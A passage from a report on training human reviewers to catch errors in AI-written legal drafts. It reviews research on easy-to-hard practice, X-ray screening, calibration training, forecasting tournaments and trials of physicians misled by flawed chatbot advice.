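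Volk, Pack and Bakhtiari (2026), in *The curriculum effect in visual learning*, found less benefit from the order itself. Their participants judged which way a striped patch was tilted. One group practised on 5° tilts and then on 1° tilts, a second practised on both in random order, and a third practised only on 1° tilts. The researchers then tested everyone on 1° tilts in a new part of the screen and from a new starting angle. The two groups that had practised on the easier 5° tilts both did better than the third group, and did not differ significantly from each other.

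Results varied more in the shuffled group. People who did much better on easy tilts than on hard ones early in practice tended to do better on the final test (a correlation of 0.45). Volk and colleagues suggest that these people created their own easy-to-hard sequence by learning from the easy cases first. That is plausible, but the correlation doesn't prove it.

Classifying medical images is closer to professional review. In *Improved classification of mammograms following idealized training*, Hornsby and Love (2014) trained one group only on mammograms that an earlier study had found relatively unambiguous, and another on a representative range. The easy-only group was more accurate on a range of test cases, but struggled with cases very unlike those in its training. Hornsby and Love explain the higher accuracy by proposing that people decide by recalling a few similar cases, so ambiguous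 examples add noise to their memory. No participants moved from easy to hard cases, so the experiment did not test easy-to-hard training, although it is sometimes cited in favour of it.

Roads, Xu and colleagues (2018), in *The easy-to-hard training advantage with real-world medical images*, add that neither of Hornsby and Love's groups transferred its learning to the hard mammograms. In their own experiment, 62 students learned to tell melanomas from harmless skin lesions over 384 trials with feedback. Half started with easy images and half with hard ones. Both groups improved by about the same amount on new images. Two weeks later, the easy-first group had lost less of its skill on easy and medium images, but not on hard ones. The sample was only big enough to detect a large difference, so the experiment may have missed a smaller advantage.

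These experiments give trainers good reason to include easy cases, since people who practised only on hard ones did worse in all three studies that made the comparison. The evidence for putting easy cases first is much weaker. Random order did worse than easy-to-hard order in one experiment and about equally well in another. An easy start gave no clear benefit on the hard mammograms and skin lesions, which are probably the closest match to subtle errors.

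### The argument for a 15.87% error rate

Some theorists have tried to calculate how hard practice should be. Wilson, Shenhav and colleagues (2019), in *The Eighty Five Percent Rule for optimal learning*, consider a learner who has to choose between two answers. Each item gives the learner a signal, which consists of a true value, Δ, plus random noise from a normal distribution. A large Δ makes the item easy. The learner's skill, β, is 1 divided by the standard deviation of the noise. An error occurs when the noise is large enough to push the signal to the wrong side of zero, so

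error rate = F(−βΔ)

where F is the cumulative normal distribution. The learner improves by gradient descent, which means making small adjustments in whichever direction reduces the error rate fastest. It therefore learns most from items on which a little more skill would prevent the most errors:

speed of learning ∝ Δ × p(βΔ)

Here p is the height of the normal curve. A little more skill barely improves accuracy on very easy items, where the learner is already almost always right, or on very hard ones, where the learner is guessing. Learning is fastest when βΔ = 1, which gives an error rate of F(−1), or about 15.87%.

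As the learner's skill grows, the items have to get harder (Δ has to shrink) to keep the error rate constant. Skill then eventually grows with the square root of practice time. If difficulty stays constant instead, skill grows far more slowly, roughly with the square root of the logarithm of practice time.

The 15.87% is the share of practice items the trainee gets wrong, not the share of drafts that contain an error. If only 15% of drafts contained errors, a trainee could reach 85% accuracy by accepting everything. If half the drafts are wrong and the trainee has no bias toward flagging or accepting, the 15.87% target corresponds to a d′ of 2.

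The decimals in the optimal error rate mean little. The formula implies that a learner who makes errors 10% of the time still learns at 93% of the maximum speed, and one who makes errors 25% of the time learns at 89%. Wilson and colleagues also calculate that the best error rate would be about 18% or 25% under two other noise distributions. They tested the rule in simulations of two small neural networks and of a model of how monkeys learn to judge motion, but not on people.

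The assumptions fit long texts poorly. A two-page letter contains dozens of claims rather than a single signal, and a reviewer may miss an error because they never checked that sentence. People can also learn in jumps rather than by small adjustments. One well-explained mistake may teach a trainee to compare every deadline with the statute. Wilson and colleagues acknowledge that order would make no difference to a learner with perfect memory who updated by Bayes' rule. The calculation also maximises the speed of learning during practice, while a trainer cares about what trainees can do months later.

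Trainers would struggle to hit the target anyway, because a trainee who judges 17 of 20 drafts correctly could have a true accuracy anywhere from about 64% to 95%. Trainers can still use the score as a rough guide, giving harder drafts to trainees who get almost everything right and easier ones to those who are close to guessing.

### When mixed or difficult practice works better

Some conditions slow people down in training but improve their later performance. Psychologists call these "desirable difficulties." *A Special Issue Introduction*, an overview of cognitive psychology in education, describes two. Spacing means spreading practice out over time, so that people forget a little between sessions, which seems to strengthen later learning. Interleaving means mixing different kinds of cases instead of finishing one kind before starting the next.

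Reviewers need mixed practice because nobody at work will tell them which type of error to expect. After a week of only false citations, a trainee may check citations and little else. But mixing isn't always better. *The dynamic interplay between in-context and in-weight learning* cites a finding that people learned categories better from grouped examples when a simple rule defined the category, and from mixed examples when no simple rule did. AI errors include both kinds of category. Reviewers can often apply a rule to check whether a source supports a claim, but no simple rule identifies a letter that is misleading even though every sentence in it is accurate.

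A compromise is to group practice by type first and mix the types later. In *Blocked training facilitates learning of multiple schemas*, participants learned the patterns behind two kinds of story. Those who saw each kind separately before seeing them mixed did better than those who had the separate practice in the middle or at the end. The result held in a second sample.

Some experiments support starting with hard cases. *Differences in the Time Course of Learning* (Garcia, Kuai and Kourtzi, 2013) found that people improved more at telling visual patterns apart after hard training than after easy training. That result is evidence against training only on easy cases, but not against starting with them and moving to harder ones. Roads and colleagues describe a more direct challenge to easy-first training, an experiment by Spiering and Ashby in which people had to sort patterns by width and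 orientation together. Those who began with hard items learned faster and transferred their learning better. The hard items seem to have forced them to abandon simple rules based on one feature. When people could put the right rule into words, order made no difference.

Trainees who start with obvious errors may conclude that wrong answers look wrong, because they can catch a deadline of 900 days just by reading the draft. That assumption will fail on the first plausible error. Trainers can avoid this by choosing errors that are easy to catch with the right check but invisible without it. For example, the draft might give a deadline of 28 days while the first line of the cited page gives 14. The trainee then practises the same check that subtle errors will require. It may also help to include one very subtle error on the first day, let everyone miss it, and then explain it.

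### First impressions of an AI system

The order of practice may also affect how much trainees trust the model. Nourani, King and Ragan (2020), in *The Role of Domain Expertise in User Trust*, showed 40 pictures of insects and similar animals to people who had studied entomology and people who had not. A simulated AI system named each animal and highlighted the parts of the picture that supposedly supported its answer. It was right about 19 pictures and wrong about 21. Some participants saw all the correct answers first, and others saw all the wrong ones first. The 111 people whose data were analysed rated their trust after every five pictures.

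The order mattered only for people who knew the subject. Those who saw the correct answers first began with high trust and lowered it as errors appeared, while those who saw the errors first began with low trust and barely raised it, even though every later answer was right. One of them noticed the improvement but still distrusted the system because its early mistakes were "too scandalous". Novices trusted the system too much in either order and overestimated its accuracy, probably because they couldn't recognise the errors.

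Nourani and colleagues measured trust, not how many errors people caught, and their system was far less accurate than current models. Both orders also mixed easy and hard pictures, so the experiment doesn't show whether catching obvious errors first makes people overconfident. But it does suggest that once a trainer reveals each error, novices may respond as the entomologists did, and an early run of bad drafts could leave them suspicious of good ones. Some suspicion may be useful, since Reichenbach and colleagues' students checked more after they had seen an aid fail. Nourani and colleagues suggest, but did not test, showing people both correct and incorrect examples at the start, which is another reason to include clean drafts from the first session.

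### Airport X-ray screening

Airport security has the closest thing to a large, permanent programme of practice on planted errors. Screeners check X-ray images of bags for guns, knives and bombs, many of which look very different in an X-ray than in real life. Real threats are so rare that screeners get little practice and almost no feedback on the job. According to *Expertise, Automation and Trust in X-Ray Screening of Cabin Baggage*, several studies have found that screeners need computer-based training to reach and maintain a high detection rate, and international rules require initial and recurrent training.

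Such training can adapt to each screener. As the screener improves, the program might turn a knife so that only its edge shows, hide it behind other objects or use a fuller bag. But evidence that screeners need training doesn't show that the training has to run from easy to hard. To test that, researchers would have to compare the easy-to-hard order with a random order of the same images. Working screeners' skill also partly reflects selection. *Traditional Visual Search vs. X-Ray Image Inspection in Students and Professionals* notes that many European airports test applicants' visual abilities before hiring them.

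Airport screeners continue to practice on the job through threat image projection, in which software inserts a stored image of a threat into the X-ray of a real bag. *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* explains that this makes threats appear more often, which should counter the low-prevalence effect, and gives screeners regular feedback. Airports also use the screeners' responses to measure performance. The paper suggests that the feedback could improve detection by increasing motivation, but this is inferred from other research, not measured.

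Training may not carry over to unfamiliar objects. Baggage screeners learn to match what they see against remembered images of threats, so an object unlike any they remember is harder to recognise. *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage* describes a test that accounts for this by using items that did not come from the airport's training system. In the test, 124 professional screeners examined 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. Each item appeared once in an easy view and once rotated. A trainer of AI reviewers could likewise use new errors and place each one in two drafts, one where it is easy to find and one where it is hard. The trainer could then tell whether a trainee struggles with a type of error or only with finding it in a difficult text.

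Another approach is to teach people what is safe. In *Improved X-ray baggage screening sensitivity with 'targetless' search training*, novices learned to recognise 14 categories of permitted items instead of learning what threats look like. Across four experiments, they could search simulated bags effectively this way. The equivalent for text is to check each claim against a source instead of looking for known types of error. This might help reviewers catch errors that nobody has anticipated, but it would be slower, because true and false sentences can look the same, whereas a screener can recognise a hairdryer at a glance.

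### A schedule for reviewing AI drafts

Before ordering the errors, the trainer needs to know which ones are difficult. An expert's opinion may be a poor guide, because what looks easy to someone who understands the categories may not be easy for a beginner. Roads and colleagues calculated a difficulty score for each skin lesion from people's judgments of how similar the images were. The scores did not significantly predict which images the students got right before training (a correlation of 0.15), but did so afterwards (0.66). The charity could ask a few newcomers to review the practice drafts, then rank the errors by how many newcomers missed each one.

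The schedule below changes one thing at a time. No organisation has tested any of its stages on people who review AI output.

| Stage | What changes | What stays the same | Nearest evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Clear errors | The trainee meets each type of error separately, then all of them mixed | One-paragraph replies about eviction, from one model | Separate practice before mixed practice helped people learn story patterns |
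| 2. Subtle errors | The errors become harder to notice | Types of error, length, topic and model | Easy-to-hard experiments with sights and sounds, with mixed results |
| 3. Longer drafts | Replies grow from one paragraph to several pages | Types and subtlety of error, topic and model | None of the experiments above |
| 4. New topic | Replies cover repairs as well as eviction | Types and subtlety of error, length and model | Practice on medical images carried over to new images, but only of the same kind |
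| 5. New model | A newer model writes the drafts | Length, topics and, for planted errors, types and subtlety | None of the experiments above |

The fifth stage is the most speculative, because a newer model may make natural errors of a kind that the course never covered.

Each stage should include clean drafts and some cases from earlier stages. Strittmatter and colleagues' results are also a reason to add an occasional draft from a later stage, in case trainees settle on a rule that works only for simple cases. These later-stage drafts shouldn't count towards the trainee's score.

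As a starting point, the charity might move trainees to harder drafts after they judge 18 of 20 correctly, and to easier ones if they get fewer than 14 right. These scores determine only what trainees practise on next. Giving them more independence in live work requires a much longer test.

Five stages of 20 drafts, at ten minutes each, would take about 17 hours. The students in the melanoma experiment judged each of 96 images four times, and the same number of draft reviews (384) would take 64 hours. Repeating drafts might save preparation time. *Perceptual learning in the identification of lung cancer in chest radiographs* (Sha, Toh and colleagues, 2020) found that novices who practised on 30 pairs of images six times did about as well on new images as those who practised on 60 pairs three times. But a trainee could easily remember the wrong deadline in a letter, so repetition probably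 works less well with text. Reviewers will have to learn more from each example than participants in perceptual experiments do, which makes the trainer's explanations more important.

A fairly simple trial could show whether ranking the drafts is worth the effort. Researchers would randomly assign trainees to review the same drafts either in order from obvious to subtle errors or shuffled, give both groups the same feedback, and test everyone a month later on new subtle errors. They would need about 64 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of half a standard deviation, so several organisations would probably have to run the trial together.

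## Calibration training for reviewers

Even well-trained reviewers will miss some subtle errors, so they need to know which of their verdicts are uncertain enough to pass to someone else. This depends partly on calibration. When a well-calibrated reviewer says "80% sure", they are right about 80% of the time. Psychologists have trained people in calibration since the 1950s, mostly with questions whose answers could be looked up.

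### How the Brier score works

The Brier score measures how far a reviewer's stated probabilities were from the actual outcomes. For each verdict, we take the stated probability of being right, subtract 1 if the verdict was right or 0 if it was wrong, and square the result. The score is the average of these squares. A perfect score is 0, and a reviewer who always says 50% scores 0.25.

Suppose a trainee at the housing charity gives 20 verdicts, says "90% sure" each time and gets 14 right. Each right verdict adds (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01 and each wrong one adds 0.9² = 0.81, so the score is (14 × 0.01 + 6 × 0.81)/20 = 0.25. That is no better than saying 50% throughout. Saying 70% each time would have given a better score of (14 × 0.09 + 6 × 0.49)/20 = 0.21. The verdicts are the same either way, so the better score doesn't mean the trainee caught more errors.

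We can see where a score comes from by grouping the verdicts by stated confidence and splitting the score into three parts:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

reliability = (1/N) Σ nₖ(fₖ − oₖ)²

resolution = (1/N) Σ nₖ(oₖ − o)²

uncertainty = o(1 − o)

Here N is the number of verdicts, nₖ is the number given with confidence fₖ, oₖ is the share of those that were right, and o is the share of all verdicts that were right. Reliability is the penalty for poor calibration, so lower is better. Resolution is higher when the verdicts a reviewer feels sure about are right more often than the others. Uncertainty depends only on o.

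The three trainees below all got 14 of 20 verdicts right.

| Stated confidence | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% on all 20 | 0.04 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.25 |
| 70% on all 20 | 0 | 0 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| 90% on ten (9 right), 50% on ten (5 right) | 0 | 0.04 | 0.21 | 0.17 |

Suppose the charity's lawyer has time to re-check ten of the 20 drafts and always gets them right. The third trainee sends the lawyer the ten 50% verdicts, and the charity ends up with 19 right decisions. The second trainee knows that some verdicts are wrong but not which, so the lawyer has to pick ten at random, and the charity ends up with 17 right decisions on average. The first trainee sees no reason to send the lawyer anything, so the charity ends up with 14.

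Calibration matters most when the charity has a fixed rule, such as referring every verdict below 80%. A trainee who can tell strong verdicts from weak ones as well as the third trainee might still say 99% and 85% instead of 90% and 50%. This trainee would refer nothing, even though half of the 85% verdicts were wrong. Calibration training can fix that by teaching the trainee that the verdicts they feel 85% sure of are right only half the time. It can't do much for the second trainee, who has no sense of which verdicts are weak.

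A reviewer can also get a good score without doing any work. If 2% of drafts contain errors, a reviewer who opens none of them and gives each a 2% chance of containing an error is perfectly calibrated and scores about 0.02. This is the deference baseline again, recognizable by its resolution of zero.

Asking reviewers for the probability that a draft contains an error is better than asking how confident they are in their verdict. Stone and Opel (2000), in *Training to Improve Calibration and Discrimination*, explain why with a similar case. A reviewer who gives some drafts a 25% chance of error and others 75% is usefully separating them. If we convert those answers into confidence in a verdict, the reviewer is 75% sure every time and appears to have no resolution. Asking about the draft also makes trainees easier to compare, because the uncertainty term then depends on the share of faulty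 drafts, which the trainer controls.

### Training on questions with known answers

*Efforts to improve the accuracy of our judgments* describes the usual calibration exercise, in which people assign probabilities to factual statements, check whether the statements are true, and track their results. They can answer hundreds of questions in a few hours, and might learn that they are right only 65% of the time when they feel 80% sure. They can then say 65% when they feel 80% sure.

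*Training for calibration* (Lichtenstein and Fischhoff, 1980) reports the classic experiments. In the first, people completed 11 sessions of 200 general-knowledge questions. After each session, the researchers showed them a graph of their calibration and discussed it with them for five to ten minutes. Calibration improved considerably, but almost all of the improvement came after the first round of feedback. A second experiment with three sessions showed the same pattern. The skill carried over modestly to several related tasks and not at all to two others. About a third of the participants seemed to use probabilities well on some tasks before any training.

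The improvement may have lasted. For *How Well Do Probability Experts Assess Probabilities?* (1980), Lichtenstein and Fischhoff tested 15 of the people they had trained three to twelve months earlier, using 500 new or long-forgotten questions, typically about which of two cities had more people. When the trained people said they were certain, they were right 96% of the time. A group of 12 untrained people were right 85% of the time when they said they were certain, and they said so more than twice as often. Both groups knew about the same amount, with the trained group answering 67% of the questions correctly and the untrained group 68%.

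But the researchers had not assigned people to these two groups at random, and they warned that the trained group might just have been lucky with the difficulty of the test. People tend to be overconfident on hard questions and underconfident on easy ones, because their confidence changes less than their accuracy does. Even after training, when the group's accuracy rose by 10 points from hard to easy questions, its average confidence rose by only about 3 points. The test was about as hard as the training, so the habits they had learned still suited it.

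This hard–easy effect is a problem for graded exposure, which deliberately makes the cases harder. A trainee who has learned to be well calibrated on obvious errors will probably be overconfident when the errors become subtle. The trainer should therefore recheck calibration at every stage and show trainees separate results for easy and hard drafts.

### Better judgment or just less confidence

Knowing about overconfidence can make people underconfident. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff also tested eight researchers who had studied calibration, including themselves. The eight got 75% of the questions right, but their average confidence was only 68%.

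Something similar seems to have happened in Kelly and Mandel (2024), *The effect of calibration training on the calibration of intelligence analysts' judgments*. Seventy Canadian intelligence analysts took a commercial online course lasting three to four hours, with repeated tests and feedback. The course taught two techniques:

- In the equivalent bet test, people imagine choosing between two ways to win $1,000. They win the first bet if their answer is right. The second is a spin of a wheel that pays out with the probability they have just stated. If they prefer the wheel, they should lower their confidence, and if they prefer to bet on their answer, they should raise it.
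- In a premortem, they assume that their answer is wrong, think of reasons why, and adjust their estimate.

Before and after the course, the analysts did two tasks on city populations. In the first, they gave a range that they were 90% sure contained the true number. They had been overconfident, and the course improved their calibration. In the second, they judged statements true or false. They had been underconfident, and the course made them more underconfident. Analysts who improved on one task were no more likely than the rest to improve on the other.

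There was no untrained group, but practice alone does not easily explain the opposite results on the two tasks. Kelly and Mandel conclude that the course mainly lowered confidence and did not make people better at judging how much they knew. They note that the course paid much more attention to overconfidence than to underconfidence. A less confident reviewer refers more cases, and a lawyer who receives every easy case has less time for the difficult ones. Trainers should therefore correct underconfidence as well as overconfidence.

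Considering both sides is a more balanced alternative to the premortem. Koriat, Lichtenstein and Fischhoff (1980), in *Reasons for Confidence*, suspected that people become overconfident because they look for evidence that supports their chosen answer and disregard the rest. They had people list reasons for and against each answer before choosing one. Lichtenstein and Fischhoff described this kind of redesign as moderately successful at reducing overconfidence. A reviewer could note the best reason to accept a draft and the best reason to reject it before giving a probability.

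Stone and Opel tested whether calibration training also helps people tell right answers from wrong ones. They showed 84 students slides of artworks and asked how likely each work was to come from the later of two periods. Between two rounds of 100 slides, one randomly chosen group received a few minutes of personal feedback on their calibration. Another group heard a half-hour lecture on art history, and a third did an unrelated task. The table shows results before and after training. Overconfidence is average confidence minus the percentage correct.

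| Training | Correct, hard slides | Overconfidence, hard slides | Overconfidence, easy slides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback on calibration | 56% → 58% | 19 → 11 points | 4 → −2 points |
| Lecture on art history | 57% → 71% | 18 → 18 points | 4 → 11 points |
| Neither | 58% → 60% | 19 → 17 points | 5 → 2 points |

In Stone and Opel's study, feedback made people less overconfident but not noticeably better at dating art. A lecture on the subject made them much better at it, but their confidence rose at least as much as their accuracy. Similarly, a course on eviction law might help reviewers catch more errors but also make them too sure that they have caught them all. Following subject teaching with feedback on confidence would be sensible, although the study did not test the two together.

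### The Good Judgment Project

The largest trials of this kind of training took place in forecasting tournaments that US intelligence agencies sponsored from 2011 to 2015. Volunteers on a team called the Good Judgment Project gave probabilities for questions such as whether Silvio Berlusconi would leave office before 2012, and could update them until the question closed. The researchers randomly assigned some volunteers to a short course. *Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers, Ungar and colleagues, 2014) reports on the first two years, and *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) covers all four years.

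The course took about 45 minutes in the first year and never more than an hour. It taught people to start from a base rate (how often similar events have happened), average several estimates, and watch for overconfidence and confirmation bias. Short quizzes checked their understanding.

Trained forecasters who worked alone had Brier scores 6% to 12% better than untrained ones, depending on the year. In the first year, the trained forecasters averaged 0.38 and the untrained ones 0.42. The project used a version of the score that runs from 0 to 2, so these figures are twice what the formula above would give. The advantage was about 0.3 to 0.6 of the standard deviation between forecasters, which is impressive for an hour's teaching. Chang and colleagues left out people who had answered few questions, so the figures describe those who kept going.

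The benefit of training lasted through tournaments of eight to ten months. Forecasters could reopen the course at any time and regularly saw their scores, so this doesn't quite show that people remember a single lesson for that long. But experience alone didn't produce the same benefit, since untrained forecasters who returned for another year did no better than untrained newcomers.

Unlike the feedback in Stone and Opel's experiment, the course improved resolution as well as calibration, probably because it taught people how to find and use evidence as well as how sure to be. Chang and colleagues found that forecasts were more accurate when people said they had compared the event with similar ones, though forecasters chose when to do this. In some years, part of the course's benefit also seems to have come from trained forecasters updating their estimates more often.

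Reviewers can use base rates too. If the lawyer's records show that the model gets 5% of deadlines wrong, a trainee can start at 5% for each deadline and adjust up or down based on the sources. But the base rate has to come from real work, because practice material contains far more errors. Suppose a warning sign, such as an out-of-date citation, is four times as common in faulty drafts as in sound ones. In practice material where half of the drafts are faulty, a draft with this sign has an 80% chance of being faulty. If only 2% of drafts are faulty, the chance is about 8% ((0.02 × 4) / (0.02 × 4 + 0.98)). A trainee who learned to say 80% in practice would be well calibrated on that material but would greatly overestimate the chance of error at work.

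Even shorter training may help a little. In *Calibration training for improving probabilistic judgments using an interactive app* (Gruetzemacher, Lee and Paradice, 2023), 153 business students made 52 forecasts about college football over 11 weeks. Less than 30 minutes of the more challenging version of the training modestly reduced overconfidence and improved accuracy. The study was exploratory and relied on comparing matched students. *Stay calibrated* (2025), the Behavioural Insights Team's guide for organisations, states flatly that "calibration is trainable". The evidence supports this for questions that someone can score, and less clearly for other questions.

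### Training, teams and selection

The Good Judgment Project selected its well-known "superforecasters" for their accuracy, though people sometimes credit their results to the training. The researchers put the 60 most accurate forecasters from the first year, about the top 2%, into five elite teams for the second. The second-year scores from Mellers and colleagues show how much better these teams did than everyone else. The columns show when people made their forecasts, and lower scores are better.

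| Group | First week of a question | Middle two weeks | Last week |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alone, no training | 0.46 | 0.39 | 0.26 |
| Alone, with training | 0.42 | 0.36 | 0.24 |
| Ordinary team, no training | 0.38 | 0.32 | 0.16 |
| Ordinary team, with training | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.16 |
| Superforecasters | 0.25 | 0.19 | 0.07 |

For people working alone, joining a team made more difference than taking the course. Within teams, the course clearly helped only in the middle period. The superforecasters scored 0.09 to 0.15 better than ordinary teams, but the course never improved scores by more than 0.04, so training can't explain most of their lead. A third of the superforecasters had reached the top without the course, because the researchers took five people from each of the first year's 12 groups, and four of those groups had received no training.

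The best forecasters' lead wasn't mainly luck either. If it had been, they would have fallen back towards the average, but *Identifying and cultivating superforecasters as a method of improving probabilistic predictions* (Mellers, 2015) reports that they didn't in either of two years. They also worked much harder, making 7.8 forecasts per question compared with 1.6 in ordinary teams. No top forecasters stayed in ordinary teams for comparison, so the experiment can't separate their ability from the effect of working with other excellent and highly motivated people. *The psychology of intelligence analysis* (2015), which followed 743 forecasters over two years, found that cognitive ability, political knowledge and open-mindedness predicted accuracy, as did training and teamwork.

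This weakens one of the hopes in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, whose idea of "superjudges" was partly inspired by forecasting. An organisation that wants excellent reviewers should probably expect a short course to make its existing reviewers only somewhat better. Finding the best reviewers and letting them confer may achieve more, but the organisation needs a record of verdicts it can score to identify them.

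### Confidence in oneself and in the AI

So far, confidence has meant how sure people are of their own judgments. A reviewer who disagrees with a model also has to judge how reliable the model is, and misjudging their own reliability or the model's can lead to the same bad decision.

Suppose a reviewer and a model answer yes-or-no questions independently. The reviewer is right 70% of the time and the model 85%. When they disagree, the reviewer is right only 29% of the time (0.7 × 0.15 divided by 0.7 × 0.15 + 0.3 × 0.85). A reviewer who overestimates their own accuracy at 90% would expect to be right in 61% of disagreements. So would one who estimates their accuracy correctly but thinks the model is right only 60% of the time. Both would overrule the model when they shouldn't, but the first needs feedback on their own answers and the second on the model's.

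In *Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023), 249 people answered logic questions with advice from an AI system. Those who overestimated their own performance tended to rely on the AI too little. A tutorial designed to expose this overestimation made their self-assessments more accurate and helped them use the advice more appropriately, but it could make things worse for people who had underestimated themselves. A trainer should therefore measure trainees' self-assessment before deciding who needs such a tutorial. The problem in this study was too little reliance on the AI, and a tutorial that makes people trust a model more could lead them to catch fewer of its errors.

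Other researchers have tried to teach people where a model is reliable. *Teaching Humans When To Defer to a Classifier via Exemplars* (Mozannar, Satyanarayan and Sontag, 2022) used an algorithm to choose a small set of examples that represented the AI's strengths and weaknesses. People worked through the examples and drew their own lessons about similar cases. Those who drew the right lessons did better on the task afterwards, though they may have been more able to begin with. A follow-up, *Effective Human-AI Teams via Learned Natural Language Rules and Onboarding* (Mozannar and colleagues, 2023), used a language model to write the lessons as rules. At the housing charity, one such rule might be that the model is reliable on notice periods except for tenancies that began before a change in the law. It found that teaching people these rules could make them and the AI more accurate together.

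These early experiments used models that are now obsolete, and the rules taught in them describe a particular model. If reviewers keep following the old rule about tenancies after the charity adopts a new model, they might check drafts that are now reliable and become careless about others. Someone would have to collect enough of the new model's errors to write new rules, which gets harder as errors become rarer.

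Research on both kinds of confidence continued in 2026. In the curriculum Raka and colleagues propose, trainees rate their confidence in their own checking. In *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, feedback changed people's confidence in the model.

### When nobody can score the answers

Weather forecasters, expert bridge players and people who bet on horse races are among those best known for good calibration, and Mellers and colleagues point out that all of them get clear, repeated feedback. But a reviewer of AI output may never learn whether a verdict was right, especially when the model's knowledge exceeds that of anyone available to check its output.

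Lichtenstein and Fischhoff found that calibration training carried over to only some tasks, even among tasks that all involved estimating probabilities, so practice on quiz questions may not make reviewers better calibrated. Confidence may also rest on different clues in the two tasks. Someone answering a quiz question can notice how easily the answer came to mind, while a reviewer may respond to how clearly a draft reads, which is a poor clue when the model writes its mistakes as fluently as the rest. In the Czech experiment on recognising AI-written text, people without feedback were right less than half the time when they felt most certain.

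*A Subjectivist View of Calibration* (Kadane and Lichtenstein, 1982) also raises a theoretical problem. It shows that people who learn the outcome of each event before judging the next should always expect to be well calibrated. Without this feedback, people judging a set of similar events should expect good calibration only if they regard the events as independent.

A model's errors often aren't independent. Suppose the model writes 50 letters that all give the same notice period, and the reviewer is 90% sure the period is correct. The reviewer reasonably gives each letter a 90% chance of being right. But the letters are either all right or all wrong, so the reviewer will look underconfident or badly overconfident, and never calibrated. If the reviewer learned whether the first letter was right, they could correct their confidence in the other 49. Kadane and Lichtenstein suggest that efforts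 to train people to be calibrated may be misplaced. That seems too pessimistic when feedback is available, but their result is a good reason not to judge reviewers on a batch of letters that could all share one mistake.

Measuring calibration also takes many verdicts. If a reviewer says "90% sure" on 30 drafts and gets 24 right, their true accuracy could be anywhere from about 63% to 90%, which is too wide a range to tell whether they are overconfident. At ten minutes per draft, a session of 200 questions, as in the 1980 training, would take more than 33 hours. Trainers could save time by asking for a probability on each important claim instead of each letter. At two minutes per claim, 200 claims would take under seven hours. The claims should come from many different letters, because those in one letter may share a source and be wrong together.

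For live work, the charity could ask reviewers to predict an outcome it will soon know. A reviewer might estimate the probability that the lawyer would change a draft after an hour with the sources, and the lawyer could then spend an hour on each draft in a random sample. This would give reviewers regular feedback on realistic cases and help them decide what to refer. However, it would teach them to predict the lawyer's decisions, so a reviewer who confidently approved a draft would score well even if both of them had missed the same error.

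## Courses and warnings about AI mistakes

Practice on planted errors and calibration exercises both require many hours of cases with known answers. Telling reviewers that AI makes mistakes takes much less work, whether through a one-line warning or a course on how language models work and where they fail. It is harder to establish whether this protects people when the AI is wrong, because several otherwise good studies had no untrained group to compare against.

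### Trained physicians and flawed advice

*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial of 44 physicians who had far more AI training than most users get. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. A group led by Ihsan Ayyub Qazi at Lahore University of Management Sciences ran the trial in Pakistan from June to August 2025. The physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases, with ChatGPT-4o's recommendations available alongside the usual references. They could choose whether to consult ChatGPT, and about 70% did, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

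The researchers randomly chose 22 physicians to see ChatGPT's recommendations unaltered. For the other 22, they planted errors in three of the six. According to MedPath's *Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning*, a copy of the trial's registration, the errors were meant to be subtle but clinically significant, and trained doctors should be able to identify them. Graders who did not know each physician's group then scored the answers, giving the most points for the leading diagnosis.

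| Measure | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases | Adjusted difference (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overall diagnostic score | 84.9% | 73.3% | 14.0 points (8.3 to 19.7) |
| Leading diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% | 18.3 points (10.0 to 26.6) |

The adjusted differences come from a statistical model, so they don't equal one column minus the other. They may also understate the harm, because half the advice the second group received was sound. If the scores cover all six cases and the groups did equally well on the three with sound advice, each flawed recommendation lowered scores by about 28 points.

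The trial shows that flawed advice can still mislead people who have taken a 20-hour course. It doesn't show whether the course helped, because it had no untrained group for comparison. Untrained physicians might have lost the same 14 points or many more.

The trial also had no group without AI, so the 14 points combine the harm of bad advice with the loss of good advice. The loss of good advice could have a large effect. In a similar trial in Pakistan, *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, 58 physicians with AI training scored 71.4% if they could consult a language model and 42.6% if they could not. If the physicians in Qazi's trial needed as much help, some may have accepted a planted error because they lacked the medical knowledge to spot it, rather than because they relied too much on AI. More medical teaching would probably help those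 physicians more than another lecture on AI.

In that similar trial, the model alone scored 11.5 points higher than the physicians who consulted it. The physicians would have scored higher by deferring to it completely, so a course that only made them more sceptical could have lowered their scores.

Medical students also had mixed results with AI. In *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI*, Hayden, Blanco and colleagues (2026) gave 185 second-year students a lecture on AI's capabilities and limitations, followed by a practice case with a chatbot. The students ranked possible diagnoses before and after using the chatbot. Accuracy improved for 65 students, mostly those who had started with weak answers, and got worse for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than the remaining students did, so they seem to have noticed that it changed their minds but not whether the change was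 an improvement.

Everyone attended the lecture, so this exercise doesn't show what effect the lecture had either. Its design is still useful for training because the students committed to an answer first, so a teacher could see who had replaced a better answer with a worse one and discuss it with them. Hayden and colleagues recommend this kind of debriefing.

*Effectiveness of Informed AI Use on Clinical Competence of General Practitioners* tested doctors before and after an AI course but had no untrained group, because the researchers expected few people to repeat long tests without the incentive of the course. One solution would be to promise everyone the course and randomly assign people to take it before or after the test. With 44 physicians whose scores varied as much as those in Qazi's trial, this design would have an 80% chance of detecting a gain of about 8 points.

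### Courses compared with no course

Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, did make the comparison, though with only 36 students in their last year of school in Estonia. One randomly chosen group read about how ChatGPT works, its limitations and how to use it well. The other read only a general introduction. The students then saw eight maths puzzles with ChatGPT's answers, four of them wrong, and decided whether to use each answer.

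If we count a rejected answer as a flag, we can calculate the measures used for reviewers from the group averages.
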